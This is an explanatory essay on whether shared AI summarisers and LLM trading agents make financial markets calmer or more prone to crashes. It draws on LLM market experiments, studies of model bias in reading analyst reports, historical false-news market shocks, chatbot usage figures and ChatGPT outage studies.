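Prices can go wrong for reasons other than herding. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a classic experiment that reliably produces bubbles in groups of people. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest per period, and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal odds. After 30 periods, the experimenters redeem every share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 in cash earns 0.7 in interest per period, the same as the average dividend.

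Everyone can work out the share's true value from the instructions, yet people still overpay by a lot. Across 19 human markets, the average price typically missed the true value by about 21 units, more than the share was worth. Henning and colleagues then filled markets with 20 copies of one model. Prices typically missed by about 0.7 units with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 with GPT-4o. The worst performer, GPT-3.5, missed by about 5.

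Three of the six models nevertheless came closer to the human pattern than to the rational one. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, Mistral Large a smaller bubble with a harder crash, and GPT-3.5 a price that rose steadily throughout. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering, which the researchers had not seen in people. In three further markets, each with four copies of all six models, prices stayed near 14 twice and formed a clear bubble once. Three markets are too few to estimate how often bubbles form, but the result shows that a mix of models doesn't guarantee calm.

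The copies also resembled each other more than human traders do, and their final wealth varied less. This similarity helps as long as they all judge the value correctly. Hansen and Lee mention a related study by Muntoni (2025), in which AI agents again produced steadier prices than people, but the result depended on the models' settings and instructions. The models in these markets are also old, and the newest that either team tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025.

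### Where bubbles and copying come back

GPT-4o kept prices almost exactly right in Henning and colleagues' market, but it produced bubbles and crashes in another. *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a stock market of 100 GPT-4o traders and gives them the habits of real users of Xueqiu, a Chinese investment forum. One trader, for example, sells winning shares quickly and holds on to losing ones. The traders read news, post their opinions on a forum and see posts by others who trade like them. Optimism led to buying, which raised prices and made the traders more optimistic, until prices fell back sharply.

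Differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. Henning and colleagues asked the models to maximise earnings and gave them a value they could calculate, whereas Yang and colleagues asked them to imitate fallible people, gave them no value that was so simple to calculate, and let them talk. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, also found that models keep to the strategy in their instructions even when it loses money, and that bubbles depend on the mix of strategies in the market. On this evidence, calm depends partly on the instructions. Hansen and Lee's "human" profile made no such difference, perhaps because their task required only a short calculation whatever the profile.

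Yang and colleagues also ran a test closer to a shared false reading, in which they replaced some of the news with alarming rumours and sent these to the best-connected traders, whose posts reached many others. The traders' valuations ended 27.5% lower than in the normal market, and prices fell sharply. The ratio of sales to purchases rose from 0.5 to 1.0. The researchers describe this as panic selling, but it means the traders went from buying twice as often as they sold to buying and selling equally often. The test also mixes the two mechanisms that matter here, because some traders read the rumour itself and others picked up the mood from the forum.

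Models that ignore other traders may still copy an opinion from the text they are given. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 19 models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for their own verdict of bullish, neutral or bearish. Each report states the analyst's rating in its first sentence. They left this sentence in place, removed it, or replaced the rating with a false one that the rest of the report did not support.

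When given a false rating, the models gave the same rating in about 38% of cases on average, with a range from 11% to 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so in 34% of cases. Without the sentence stating the rating, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst in only 13% of cases, so the false sentence must have changed at least a fifth of its answers. The true ratings also had an effect. When given them, nearly every model predicted the shares' later performance with about 33% accuracy, the same as the analysts and no better than a random guess among three options. Without them, accuracy ranged from roughly 27% to 34%.

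Hu and Zhao call this herding, but the models were following a document rather than a crowd. For AI summarisers, this may be more worrying than following a crowd. A single sentence in a long report drew different models towards the same answer, which was often too optimistic. Analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish, but only 30% had later returns that justified the label.

### Cheaper information and what it costs

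Another argument that AI calms markets rests on better information rather than on how the models behave. In the Atlanta Fed session, Foucault described financial markets as an industry that produces information, and AI as a technology that makes that information cheaper. With more precise signals about companies' prospects, investors make better-informed trades and prices become more informative. Investors can share risks more easily, which lowers the cost of raising money. Banks and venture capitalists can also choose projects better and monitor them more closely.

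Foucault spent more of his talk on the costs. Trading firms can use AI to infer from market data what other people's research has already revealed. This takes some of the profit from those who did the research, so they may do less of it. Fast trading on rough information also makes slow, precise research less profitable. Both effects matter for shared errors because the people who do such research are the most likely to notice that a popular summary is wrong.

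He also presented work with Olivier Dessaint and Laurent Frésard finding that US share analysts' short-term earnings forecasts have improved over the years, but their forecasts for several years ahead have worsened. The three researchers link this to the growth of alternative data, meaning sources beyond company accounts and market prices, which mostly help predict the next few quarters. In another study Foucault cited, venture capital funds that rely heavily on data were better at picking successful projects but tended to avoid radically new ones, for which past data offer little guidance.

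Foucault is also concerned that AI needs such large investments in computing power and staff that a few firms may get far ahead of everyone else, and trading may become harder for the rest. His other concern is that the results may be hard to understand. In experiments by Foucault and his colleagues, algorithms that learned to set prices typically did not settle on the most competitive prices, and the researchers found this behaviour hard to explain or predict. Even if prices contain more information on most days, fewer people could be able to tell when they are wrong.

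### One wrong signal for everyone

Hansen and Lee tested whether traders imitate each other. Their design makes a shared error very unlikely, because the computer draws a new signal for each trade. Each signal has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the chance that all eight in a round are wrong is only about 1 in 15,000. When traders trust their own signals, their mistakes cancel out, which steadies the price.

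Now suppose the asset is worth 100, but all eight traders use the same summariser, which tells them all "blue". In the certain-news version, traders who follow the theory will all sell. The market maker treats their eight sales as eight separate pieces of bad news, and the price falls from 50 to about 0.1. By Hansen and Lee's measure, every decision would be rational and there would be no herding.

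The tested models would probably do less damage. After the first sale the price is 30, which is exactly what a blue signal is worth to a model that ignores earlier trades, so the next model has no reason to sell. The price would stay around 30, which is far too low but well above zero. Because they ignore other people's trades, the models can't mistake eight copies of one report for eight separate reports. Training them to learn from those trades would remove this protection.

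One of Hansen and Lee's variations produced something close to a shared misreading. They changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and they said so in the instructions. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. A market full of its copies would have moved in the wrong direction with no disagreement. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected. This mistake may therefore disappear as models improve, though other unexpected ways of presenting news could cause new ones.

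Hansen and Lee acknowledge that investors may also use AI to interpret information, which in their experiment would mean deciding whether a signal is white or blue, and that this could make traders' signals more alike. They left the effects of many firms using the same model to other researchers. Their results therefore don't contradict the fragility view, which is mostly about many people relying on a common source.

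People who expect calmer markets can reply that shared readings are right far more often than wrong, and that accurate shared information brought prices closer to fundamental value in Ross and colleagues' experiments. They can add that human readers, the alternative, still missed the value by 21 units in Henning and colleagues' markets despite having all the correct figures. A model that doesn't copy others is also less likely to spread a bad summary to people who hadn't seen it.

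These replies are strong for ordinary days, but they don't answer Danielsson's warning that markets may be calmer on most days and still have worse crises. Hansen and Lee found a similar pattern when they simulated trading by models they had told when to herd, even though each trader had a separate signal. After 100 trading periods, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of the runs. The average error never reached zero, because in a few runs a cascade had started from a wrong signal. In the worst run, the price was off by 99.99 out of a possible 100.

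## The view that AI summaries add little to an old weakness

Both views so far treat AI readers as a new force in markets but differ on its direction. A third view is that the change matters less than either side thinks. Investors have long acted together on single headlines that few of them checked, and whatever protects a market from a false headline should also protect it from a false summary. This section assembles the case from people who each argue only part of it, some of whom would reject the rest.

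Institutional Investor's opinion column *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* argues that the dangers regulators see in deep learning, the technique behind language models, already exist in older kinds of computer-driven investing. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) likewise write that AI does not appear to pose fundamental threats to financial stability and works through existing weaknesses, though they expect it to make crises faster and more severe. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) says that current AI probably amplifies both the good and bad effects of technology. One precedent it cites is the American stock market crash of October 1987, which it blames on portfolio insurance, an automated strategy that sold as prices fell.

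CFO Brew's *Reading between the lines at the SEC's AI in finance roundtable* (2025) reports that Mark Uyeda, then acting chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), opened the discussion by recalling that markets had taken in ticker machines, telephones and computer networks, and said that regulators should be "technology neutral". His fellow commissioner Peirce (2025) asked how the agency could avoid overreacting to the worst cases of misuse. Gensler, who chaired the SEC before Uyeda, takes the opposite view. CFO Brew quotes him as saying he would be surprised if a financial crisis in the next 10 or 20 years did not involve overreliance on a single data set or model.

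An old weakness can still get worse. If AI amplifies it, past events are a guide to the kind of trouble to expect, but a poor guide to its frequency or size. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) raises the different objection that earlier technologies informed human decision-makers, whereas AI makes decisions by itself. This is a good point about trading agents, but it supports the sceptics' view of summarisers. A summariser informs people, as a newspaper does, so the comparison with old headlines holds as long as a person decides whether to trade on the summary.

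### The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025

On Monday 7 April 2025, investors were hoping for a sign that President Trump would soften the tariffs he had announced five days earlier, and for about half an hour many of them believed they had one. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, and CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reconstructed the morning from posts and broadcasts. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, which had opened 4.7% down.

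| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | A Fox News host asks Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett replies that the president will decide what he decides. |
| 10:08–10:09 | Share prices begin to climb. |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous account on X with about 700 followers, posts that according to Hassett, Trump is considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China. This is the first known post. |
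| 10:12 | Another account, T3 Live, posts the same headline. Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts it too. |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear. |
| 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads out the headline. A colleague says that they are trying to find its source. |
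| 10:18 | CNBC has put the headline in an on-screen banner. The S&P 500 has gained about $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. |
| 10:19–10:20 | Reuters sends out the news, citing CNBC. |
| 10:33 | A CNBC reporter says that the White House press secretary has called the story "fake news". |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it. |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost about $2.5 trillion since 10:18. |
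| 12:28 | Reuters formally withdraws its alert. |

The headline misstated a real interview by presenting the host's question as Hassett's answer and adding an exception for China that neither man mentions in Czopek's account of the exchange. A chatbot might make the same kinds of summarising error, reversing a meaning and inventing a detail. Checking would have taken about a minute, because the interview had aired live more than an hour and a half earlier.

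Nobody has established who made the mistake. Hammer Capital first told NBC News that it had reacted to CNBC and Reuters, but the Reuters item it cited appeared nine minutes after its post. It later wrote that "trading desks" had begun circulating the headline at 10:09, and called the headline an incorrect interpretation of the Fox interview. A screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note also circulated, but the bank searched its emails and found no evidence that the note was real. The author could have been a hurried trader, a hoaxer or a piece of software, so although the case shows what one bad summary can do, it can't count as a recorded failure of an AI summariser.

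The person behind "Walter Bloomberg" told the *Wall Street Journal* that the headline was not on any of the main news wires, but that it seemed reliable because the market had risen by 4.5%. If the market was rising because of the headline, the price added no new evidence. Treating it as confirmation is the double counting that starts a cascade, with the price in place of the earlier diners' choices. CNBC's anchors were in a similar position because they had started by looking for a headline to explain the rise. A CNBC staff member then put the story on screen, wrongly believing that colleagues had confirmed it.

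Sceptics can point out that no chatbot is known to have played a part in the episode, and that it did little lasting damage. The S&P 500 closed only 0.2% down, as Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* noted, after its widest intraday swing since March 2020. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for all countries except China, so the traders' guess about the White House was more accurate than the evidence they based it on.

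But the quick recovery on 7 April is only limited reassurance about a false report of a disaster, because the false news that day was good. A mistaken rise hurts people who have bet on a fall, whereas a mistaken fall can force investors who have borrowed money to sell, and those sales push prices down further.

### United Airlines and an article from 2002

In September 2008, a false report of bad news began when software mistook an old article for a new one. The *Chicago Tribune* had published the article, about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company, in December 2002. Early on 7 September 2008, Florida time, a link to it appeared among the popular business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. According to Google's account in *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), its crawler, a program that scans websites for new pages, had visited that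 section 19 minutes earlier and took the link for a new one. The article had no date of its own, but the page showed that day's date above it. Google News listed the story as new in its search results, though not on its headline pages.

Nothing happened for about 33 hours. On Monday morning a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, whose newsletter covers the bonds of troubled companies, ran a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the article. In the words of the Los Angeles Times article *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, "human error compounded computer error". At 10:53 the firm sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, where much of the financial industry reads its news.

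*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reports that United's shares were at $11.85 when the summary went out and at $3 seven minutes later, 76% below Friday's close. By about 11:07, when the Nasdaq exchange halted trading, they had climbed back to around $8, so some traders had already started to buy. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, which was a strong clue that it was old.

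The recovery was slower than on 7 April 2025. By the time trading resumed at 12:30, United had denied the story and Bloomberg had corrected it, but the shares closed 11.2% down. Carvalho and colleagues used the overall market, other airline shares and the price of oil to estimate what the share price would have been without the false news. United's shares did not return to that level until the seventh day. The researchers tested several explanations, such as a loss of willing buyers or fears about credit in the week before Lehman Brothers failed, and found no support for any.

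The error also affected companies that the article was not about. Shares in four other large American airlines fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest points and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down. At the worst moment, the five airlines together had lost about $3.5 billion in value, including $1.2 billion for United. Kohli's simulation suggests that an error about one company mostly affects that company's shares, but in this case investors apparently took one airline's bankruptcy as bad news for the others.

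Shares had moved on old information before the United case. Carvalho and colleagues recall that shares of EntreMed, a biotechnology company, jumped after a front-page *New York Times* article about a scientific discovery. *Nature* had published the findings more than five months earlier, and the *Times* had already covered them less prominently. Unlike the United story, EntreMed's news was true. In both cases, the price moved when many people noticed the information at once, however long it had been public.

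### The hacked account of the Associated Press

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, someone with access to the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account tweeted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The main American share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes. KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets* (2013) cites an estimate that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. The AP and the White House denied the report almost at once, and prices recovered just as quickly.

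Observers disagreed about whether people or programs sold first. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, quotes the market researcher Eric Hunsader, who noticed that high-speed trading firms took 15 seconds to react. Programs normally react in milliseconds, so he concluded that people had made the first trades and that programs designed to follow the market then joined in. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blames a program that searched for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Two weeks later, regulators had not identified the firm behind it. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* warns that such causal claims are hard to make because the event was so fast and the algorithms are secret.

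Machines had been reading the news for years, whoever sold first. According to Gandel, Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters both sold services that scored the words in their articles as good or bad for a company or the market, in a form that trading programs could use. All the customers of one service received the same scores, so they already shared a crude machine reader. Hunsader complained that the diversity of traders had gone, leaving machines that "act like lemmings". This is nearly the same argument about fragility that was first applied to language models ten years later.

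He was too sweeping, however. Rogow reports that some trading programs avoided the crash completely because they looked for confirmation elsewhere, such as in other verified sources or the location of the tweets, and automatically stopped trading when they found none.

### A crash without false news

No false report caused the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. *‘Flash Crash’* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official account by the two US market regulators. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

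Trading volume is a poor measure of how many real buyers there are. Suppose a few fast traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around until each has changed hands ten times. That adds 10,000 contracts to the volume, and the program sells 900 more in response, although no new buyers have arrived. Something like this happened at the worst point of the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the finding that high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, almost half of all the trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

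The trouble spread from these contracts to individual securities, some of which traded at prices 60% or more away from those a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices had recovered. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the traders who usually stand between buyers and sellers were unwilling to take on large risky holdings, and that this is enough to cause a crash without important news. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) adds that bad news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one of the two regulators, saw "no one culprit".

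Sceptics take the Flash Crash as evidence that amplification, the last step of the chain, needs no shared misreading, and that the remedy is not specific to AI. The SEC and the exchanges responded with pauses in trading when a share's price moves too far, which work the same way whatever set off the move. But the other side can argue that if an ordinary sale could set off a crash on a nervous day, a wrong summary that prompted sales of a similar size could too.

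### Trucking shares in February 2026

A more recent fall shows how little information can move a whole industry. On 12 February 2026 Algorhythm Holdings, a Florida company that used to sell karaoke machines, announced that its software let customers handle three to four times as much extra freight without a matching increase in staff. SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* puts the company's market value at $6 million. The freight broker C.H. Robinson fell as much as 24% and closed 15% down, and an index of American trucking shares lost 6.6%. In Europe, the logistics company DSV lost 11%.

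Dezember and Berger report in *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks* that 17 of the 20 companies in the main American transport index lost a combined $17.4 billion, about 2,900 times the higher estimate of Algorhythm's value. Algorhythm had no American customers for its software yet. It arranged thousands of loads a month in India, whereas C.H. Robinson handled more than 100,000 shipments a day. Prices recovered somewhat as traders learned who had made the announcement, but much of the loss remained at the close.

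This case differs from the false headline because nobody has shown that the company's claims were untrue. Investors may have been reacting to the broader idea that AI would eventually threaten freight brokers. An analyst at Citigroup doubted that Algorhythm would disrupt the industry but thought it quite likely that someone would try. Shares in other industries had also been falling on fears about AI, and the whole market was weak that day, so the press release cannot account for all the losses.

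Still, most of those who sold can't have studied the evidence. The company's website crashed because so many people tried to download the ten-page paper behind the announcement, and few managed to read it. If a good summariser had told the sellers that the company was tiny and had no American customers, some of them might have waited.

### Fewer chances to catch a mistake

People who worry about shared summarisers can reply that the false reports of 2008, 2013 and 2025 spread publicly, and that those of 2008 and 2025 passed through several intermediaries. On 7 April 2025 the headline went from a small account to a large one, then to a television channel and a news agency. Each could have stopped it, and some people did raise doubts. ForexLive published a warning within three minutes of the first known post, and *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) mentions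 a Bloomberg journalist who questioned the source on X. A summariser could deliver the same mistake to every reader directly and privately, where no editor or rival would see it.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gives a small example. On a multiple-choice question about American tariff revenue in 2025, a chatbot chose the wrong answer, $320 billion. It cited four sources, but the links were redirects from a Google search service rather than the original addresses, which makes it harder to see at a glance where the figure came from. The chatbot did mention figures of $264 billion and $287 billion from other sources, so an attentive reader had some warning.

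The United case supports this reply in one important way. The mistake was on the open web for 33 hours and did no harm until it reached a channel that much of the market was watching. CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008) argues that not much would have happened without the Bloomberg terminal. The danger grew with the number of traders who shared a source, as the fragility view predicts, but that source was a terminal that had nothing to do with language models.

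Privacy would also make a mistake harder to correct. Bloomberg's own journalists noticed United's fall at 10:59 and, according to CJR, published the airline's denial at 11:06 (Carvalho and colleagues put the denial ten minutes later). They could find the cause because it was on the same screens. The White House could likewise end the tariff story by denying one sentence that everyone had seen. If thousands of people had got a wrong answer from a chatbot, reporters would have seen the price move but found no headline to explain it, and a company can hardly deny a claim it doesn't know about. The disinformation researcher Kate Starbird told NPR that corrections on social media lag far behind rumours, partly because it is often hard to find where a claim began. Finding the origin would presumably be harder still if the claim had never appeared in public.

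The same record weakens the reply in other ways. The relays of 7 April were poor filters, since prices began to rise before the first known post and the ten-minute gain was complete before Reuters sent its alert. CNBC and Reuters also gave the headline more authority than an anonymous account could have, so a system without relays loses some amplification along with the checks. Direct delivery is not new either. In 2008 Bloomberg's terminals carried a third party's summary, labelled as coming from outside, and the shares collapsed before Bloomberg's newsroom had established whether it was true.

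A headline reaches everyone within seconds, but people put questions to a chatbot at different times and in different words. A chatbot's misreading might therefore reach them over several hours, giving better-informed traders time to trade against it. Notification digests and news-terminal summaries don't have this advantage, because the same text can reach all their users at once.

DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the false tweet of 2013 never appeared on the Associated Press's own news wire. Traders who checked a second source were therefore protected. The same habit would protect someone who reads a wrong AI summary, provided that the second source isn't another summary from the same model.

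## How many people rely on the same few models

Few people use chatbots for news, but the number is growing. For this year's Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute (2026) at Oxford University used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to the chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use varies widely, from 4% in the UK to 14% in South Korea, and from 5% of the oldest age group to 17% of the youngest.

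Among people who use a chatbot for news, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, 35% ask for the latest news and 34% ask for summaries. So only about 3% or 4% of all respondents have a chatbot summarise the news for them, and their requests are spread over many different stories.

The Reuters Institute also asked people in 27 of the markets how often they click through to the original source. About 4% said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that about 44% of those users regularly click through. Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

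Such checking is a better defence than you would think from the headline number, though people may overstate how often they do it. Many people click through for more detail, but chatbot users are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the news. About half of Americans who get news from chatbots told the Pew Research Center that they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate.

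### Summaries that nobody asked for

The figures so far count only people who chose to use a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's figures leave out the AI answers at the top of search pages, as its researcher Amy Ross Arguedas and her host explain in *Our podcast* (2026). Google shows these answers, called AI Overviews, to people who run an ordinary search. The web analytics company Similarweb finds them on more than 43% of American searches in *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Use of AI Mode, a conversational version of Google that people have to select, grew quickly at first but has levelled off.

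Most of those searches have nothing to do with news or finance, and Google withholds Overviews for many breaking stories. Even so, summaries that appear unrequested probably reach far more people than summaries users ask for. The two are also merging, and in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience".

The difference matters because someone who consults a chatbot knows that the answer comes from a model, while someone who glances at a search page or a phone's notification digest may not think about who wrote the text. The digest also arrives while the news is fresh, and the reader doesn't have to ask a question to get it. Some financial articles now carry an AI summary too. *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* (LeCompte) describes a study that compares trading after articles with and without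 one. Every reader of such an article can see the same summary, whichever chatbot they prefer.

### Three companies, many brands

Use of the main chatbots has become less concentrated since early 2025. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates of visits to seven assistants' websites. The last row of the table is calculated from each assistant's share of those visits.

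| Share of web visits | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Four others | 16.6% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Chance that two random visits go to the same assistant | 60% | 56% | 38% | 40% |

The last row connects these shares to the variance formula given earlier. Suppose that everyone who asks the same assistant gets the same mistake, and that different assistants err independently. The average correlation between two visitors' errors is then the chance that they share an assistant. When that chance is 60%, even a very large crowd cancels out its mistakes only as well as 1.7 independent readers would, and when it is 40%, as well as 2.5 would. This is an improvement, but three companies still receive 93% of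 the visits. The assumption that assistants err independently is also optimistic, since Ross and colleagues found that different models' trading behaviour was positively correlated.

Web visits are an imperfect measure because they miss phone apps, assistants built into other software (such as Copilot in Windows) and Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's own apps. Momentic also leaves out the large Chinese-language assistants. Use looks much more concentrated when measured by the visitors that chatbots send to other websites. In April 2026, ChatGPT accounted for 77% of these visitors and Gemini for 9%, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026). In the United States, ChatGPT has 63% of web visits.

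Counting brands can also give a misleading picture of how many models are in use. Many products run on another company's model, as Microsoft's Copilot does on OpenAI's, so an investor who compares answers from two tools may be consulting the same model twice. But a single brand can cover several models. Anthropic released three new versions of Claude between 22 September and 7 October 2026, so two people who asked Claude a question during that period may have used different versions.

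### How investors use them

Investors use AI much more than the general public uses it for news. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors (people who invest their own money). Nearly half already used generative AI, mostly to gather and interpret information. A 10% average for the public is therefore a poor guide to AI use among the people whose trades would matter after a misread filing.

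Professionals use generative AI too, though what they do with it is less clear. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds' use rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that adopters earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than non-adopters. The advantage came from the funds' AI staff and from ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about single companies, which is roughly what a summariser does with a filing. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. FF News reports a vendor's survey of British finance staff in which 49% used AI for call summaries, but only 41% said they thoroughly reviewed and edited AI output before it went out. A vendor's survey is weak evidence, though finance staff probably had little reason to understate how much they review.

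*AI in Trading* (2026), from the industry-run Financial Markets Standards Board, gives the most reassuring account. Drawing on discussions with the board's members, it concludes that firms do not appear to use generative AI in direct trading. It says that the potential for AI to create systemic risk "appears limited", because people supervise the systems, and separate controls limit what the systems can do.

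However, one of its own illustrative cases shows how a misreading could still get through. A firm that quotes currency prices to clients uses language models to turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into signals about sentiment and the economy. The signals pass through these stages:

1. Forecasting models combine them with market data to predict prices and clients' interest.
2. Trading algorithms use the forecasts to set prices and decide how to trade.
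3. Automatic checks block any trade that breaks limits on price, size or the firm's total position.

The language model is several steps away from the market, partly because it is too slow to be closer. If it misread a central bank's statement, the final check on the firm's trades would limit the firm's loss. But that check covers only one firm, so if ten firms used the same model and each sold an amount within its own limits, every check would pass. FMSB lists correlated strategies as a possible future risk of more autonomous systems. A shared signal could produce some of that correlation with no more autonomy than in this example.

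### What happened when ChatGPT stopped working

Surveys show how many investors use a chatbot, but not whether they would have traded differently without it. Outages give better evidence because they take the tool away from everyone at times unrelated to the market. If trading changes during an outage, the missing tool is the likely cause.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used this idea to study American shares. They found eight major ChatGPT outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, and checked that no other services had failed at the same times. Trading volume fell significantly during the outages. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the research was done, give different figures for the fall. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) gives roughly 10%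 of average volume, and *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) gives roughly 6%.

Either figure is very high for a product less than a year old, but some details make it more believable. The decline began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to read and think rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just published news for people to read, and for those with more shareholders that were frequently trading institutions. Still, eight outages are a small sample, and the researchers could not see what anyone had asked ChatGPT.

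Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT provides similar evidence. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts then issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. In cryptocurrency markets, people seem to depend on AI mainly to write their trading programs. *AIDA* (2026) compares 5,868 AI outages with trading on two blockchains and finds that outages delayed new trading code, while programs already in use kept trading.

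None of this shows that ChatGPT's users were trading in the same direction, because a fall in volume could mean that buyers and sellers had both stopped. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tries to find out whether they were, using 21 outages from 2023 and 2024. It compares retail trading in a share during each five minutes of an outage with the same five minutes on the five previous trading days. Retail volume fell by 5.6% during outages. Shares also moved together less. The strongest common factor in the market explained 17% of the variation in five-minute returns on the comparison days, but only 11% when ChatGPT was down. Volatility was about 9% lower during outages.

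He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, and that some of the shared selling is overreaction, because prices tend to recover over the next few days. This is the closest thing to field evidence for the fragility view, but it is quite indirect. He infers how much people disagree from how much they trade, several of the estimates on overreaction only just reach the weakest usual level of statistical significance, and less trading could by itself make prices calmer. Cheng and colleagues interpret the outages they studied differently. They found signs that informed trading had fallen, and that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run. He also cites a study of the Italian ban by Even-Tov and colleagues, in which the correlation across investors' holdings rose when ChatGPT became unavailable. That seems to point the other way, although correlation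 among the shares in a portfolio is different from correlation among investors.

Some users presumably switched to a rival chatbot during the outages, so both studies may understate how much investors depend on AI in general. Cheng told Lee that the fear of one outage shutting down the market is "unwarranted" because large institutions use several assistants. This is a fair point about outages, but people switch because they can see that the service is down, and a wrong summary gives them no such signal.

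### Whether users of one model get the same answer

All these figures count people who use the same product. They overstate the danger somewhat, because people don't all get the same answers from it. People ask about different parts of a document, in different words, and many ask follow-up questions.

Chatbots also generate their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. This helps only if the mistake appears in some answers but not others. Suppose a model misreads 2% of documents, but only in half of its answers about them. Each of a thousand readers then faces the same 1% chance of a wrong summary as in the earlier example. But two documents in a hundred now mislead about 500 readers each, whereas in that example one in a hundred misled all thousand. The variation makes the market safer if 800 people must sell by mistake to cause trouble, but less safe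 if 300 are enough.

Personalisation is another source of variety, because many assistants remember earlier conversations and saved preferences. Zheng, in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, asked GPT models to choose between stocks and bonds after seeing a randomly chosen, irrelevant image, and found that irrelevant context can distort the choice. Two people with different histories might therefore get different advice from the same model. Tailoring a summary can also be useful. LeCompte, in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, reports research on summaries of earnings calls written to suit the reader's expertise. Compared with the raw transcripts, these summaries improved forecasts of next year's earnings by 18% for sophisticated readers and 7% for others. But if the model has mistaken a profit for a loss, the simple and technical versions will probably both contain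 the mistake.

Readers can also influence the answers they get. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 374 people and real money. According to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, participants first chose between an ordinary share fund, a similar fund with environmental and social criteria, and cash, knowing only the names. They then reconsidered their choice with a search engine, a chatbot or no help. The chatbot was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash without a label, so its users couldn't tell which model they were relying on.

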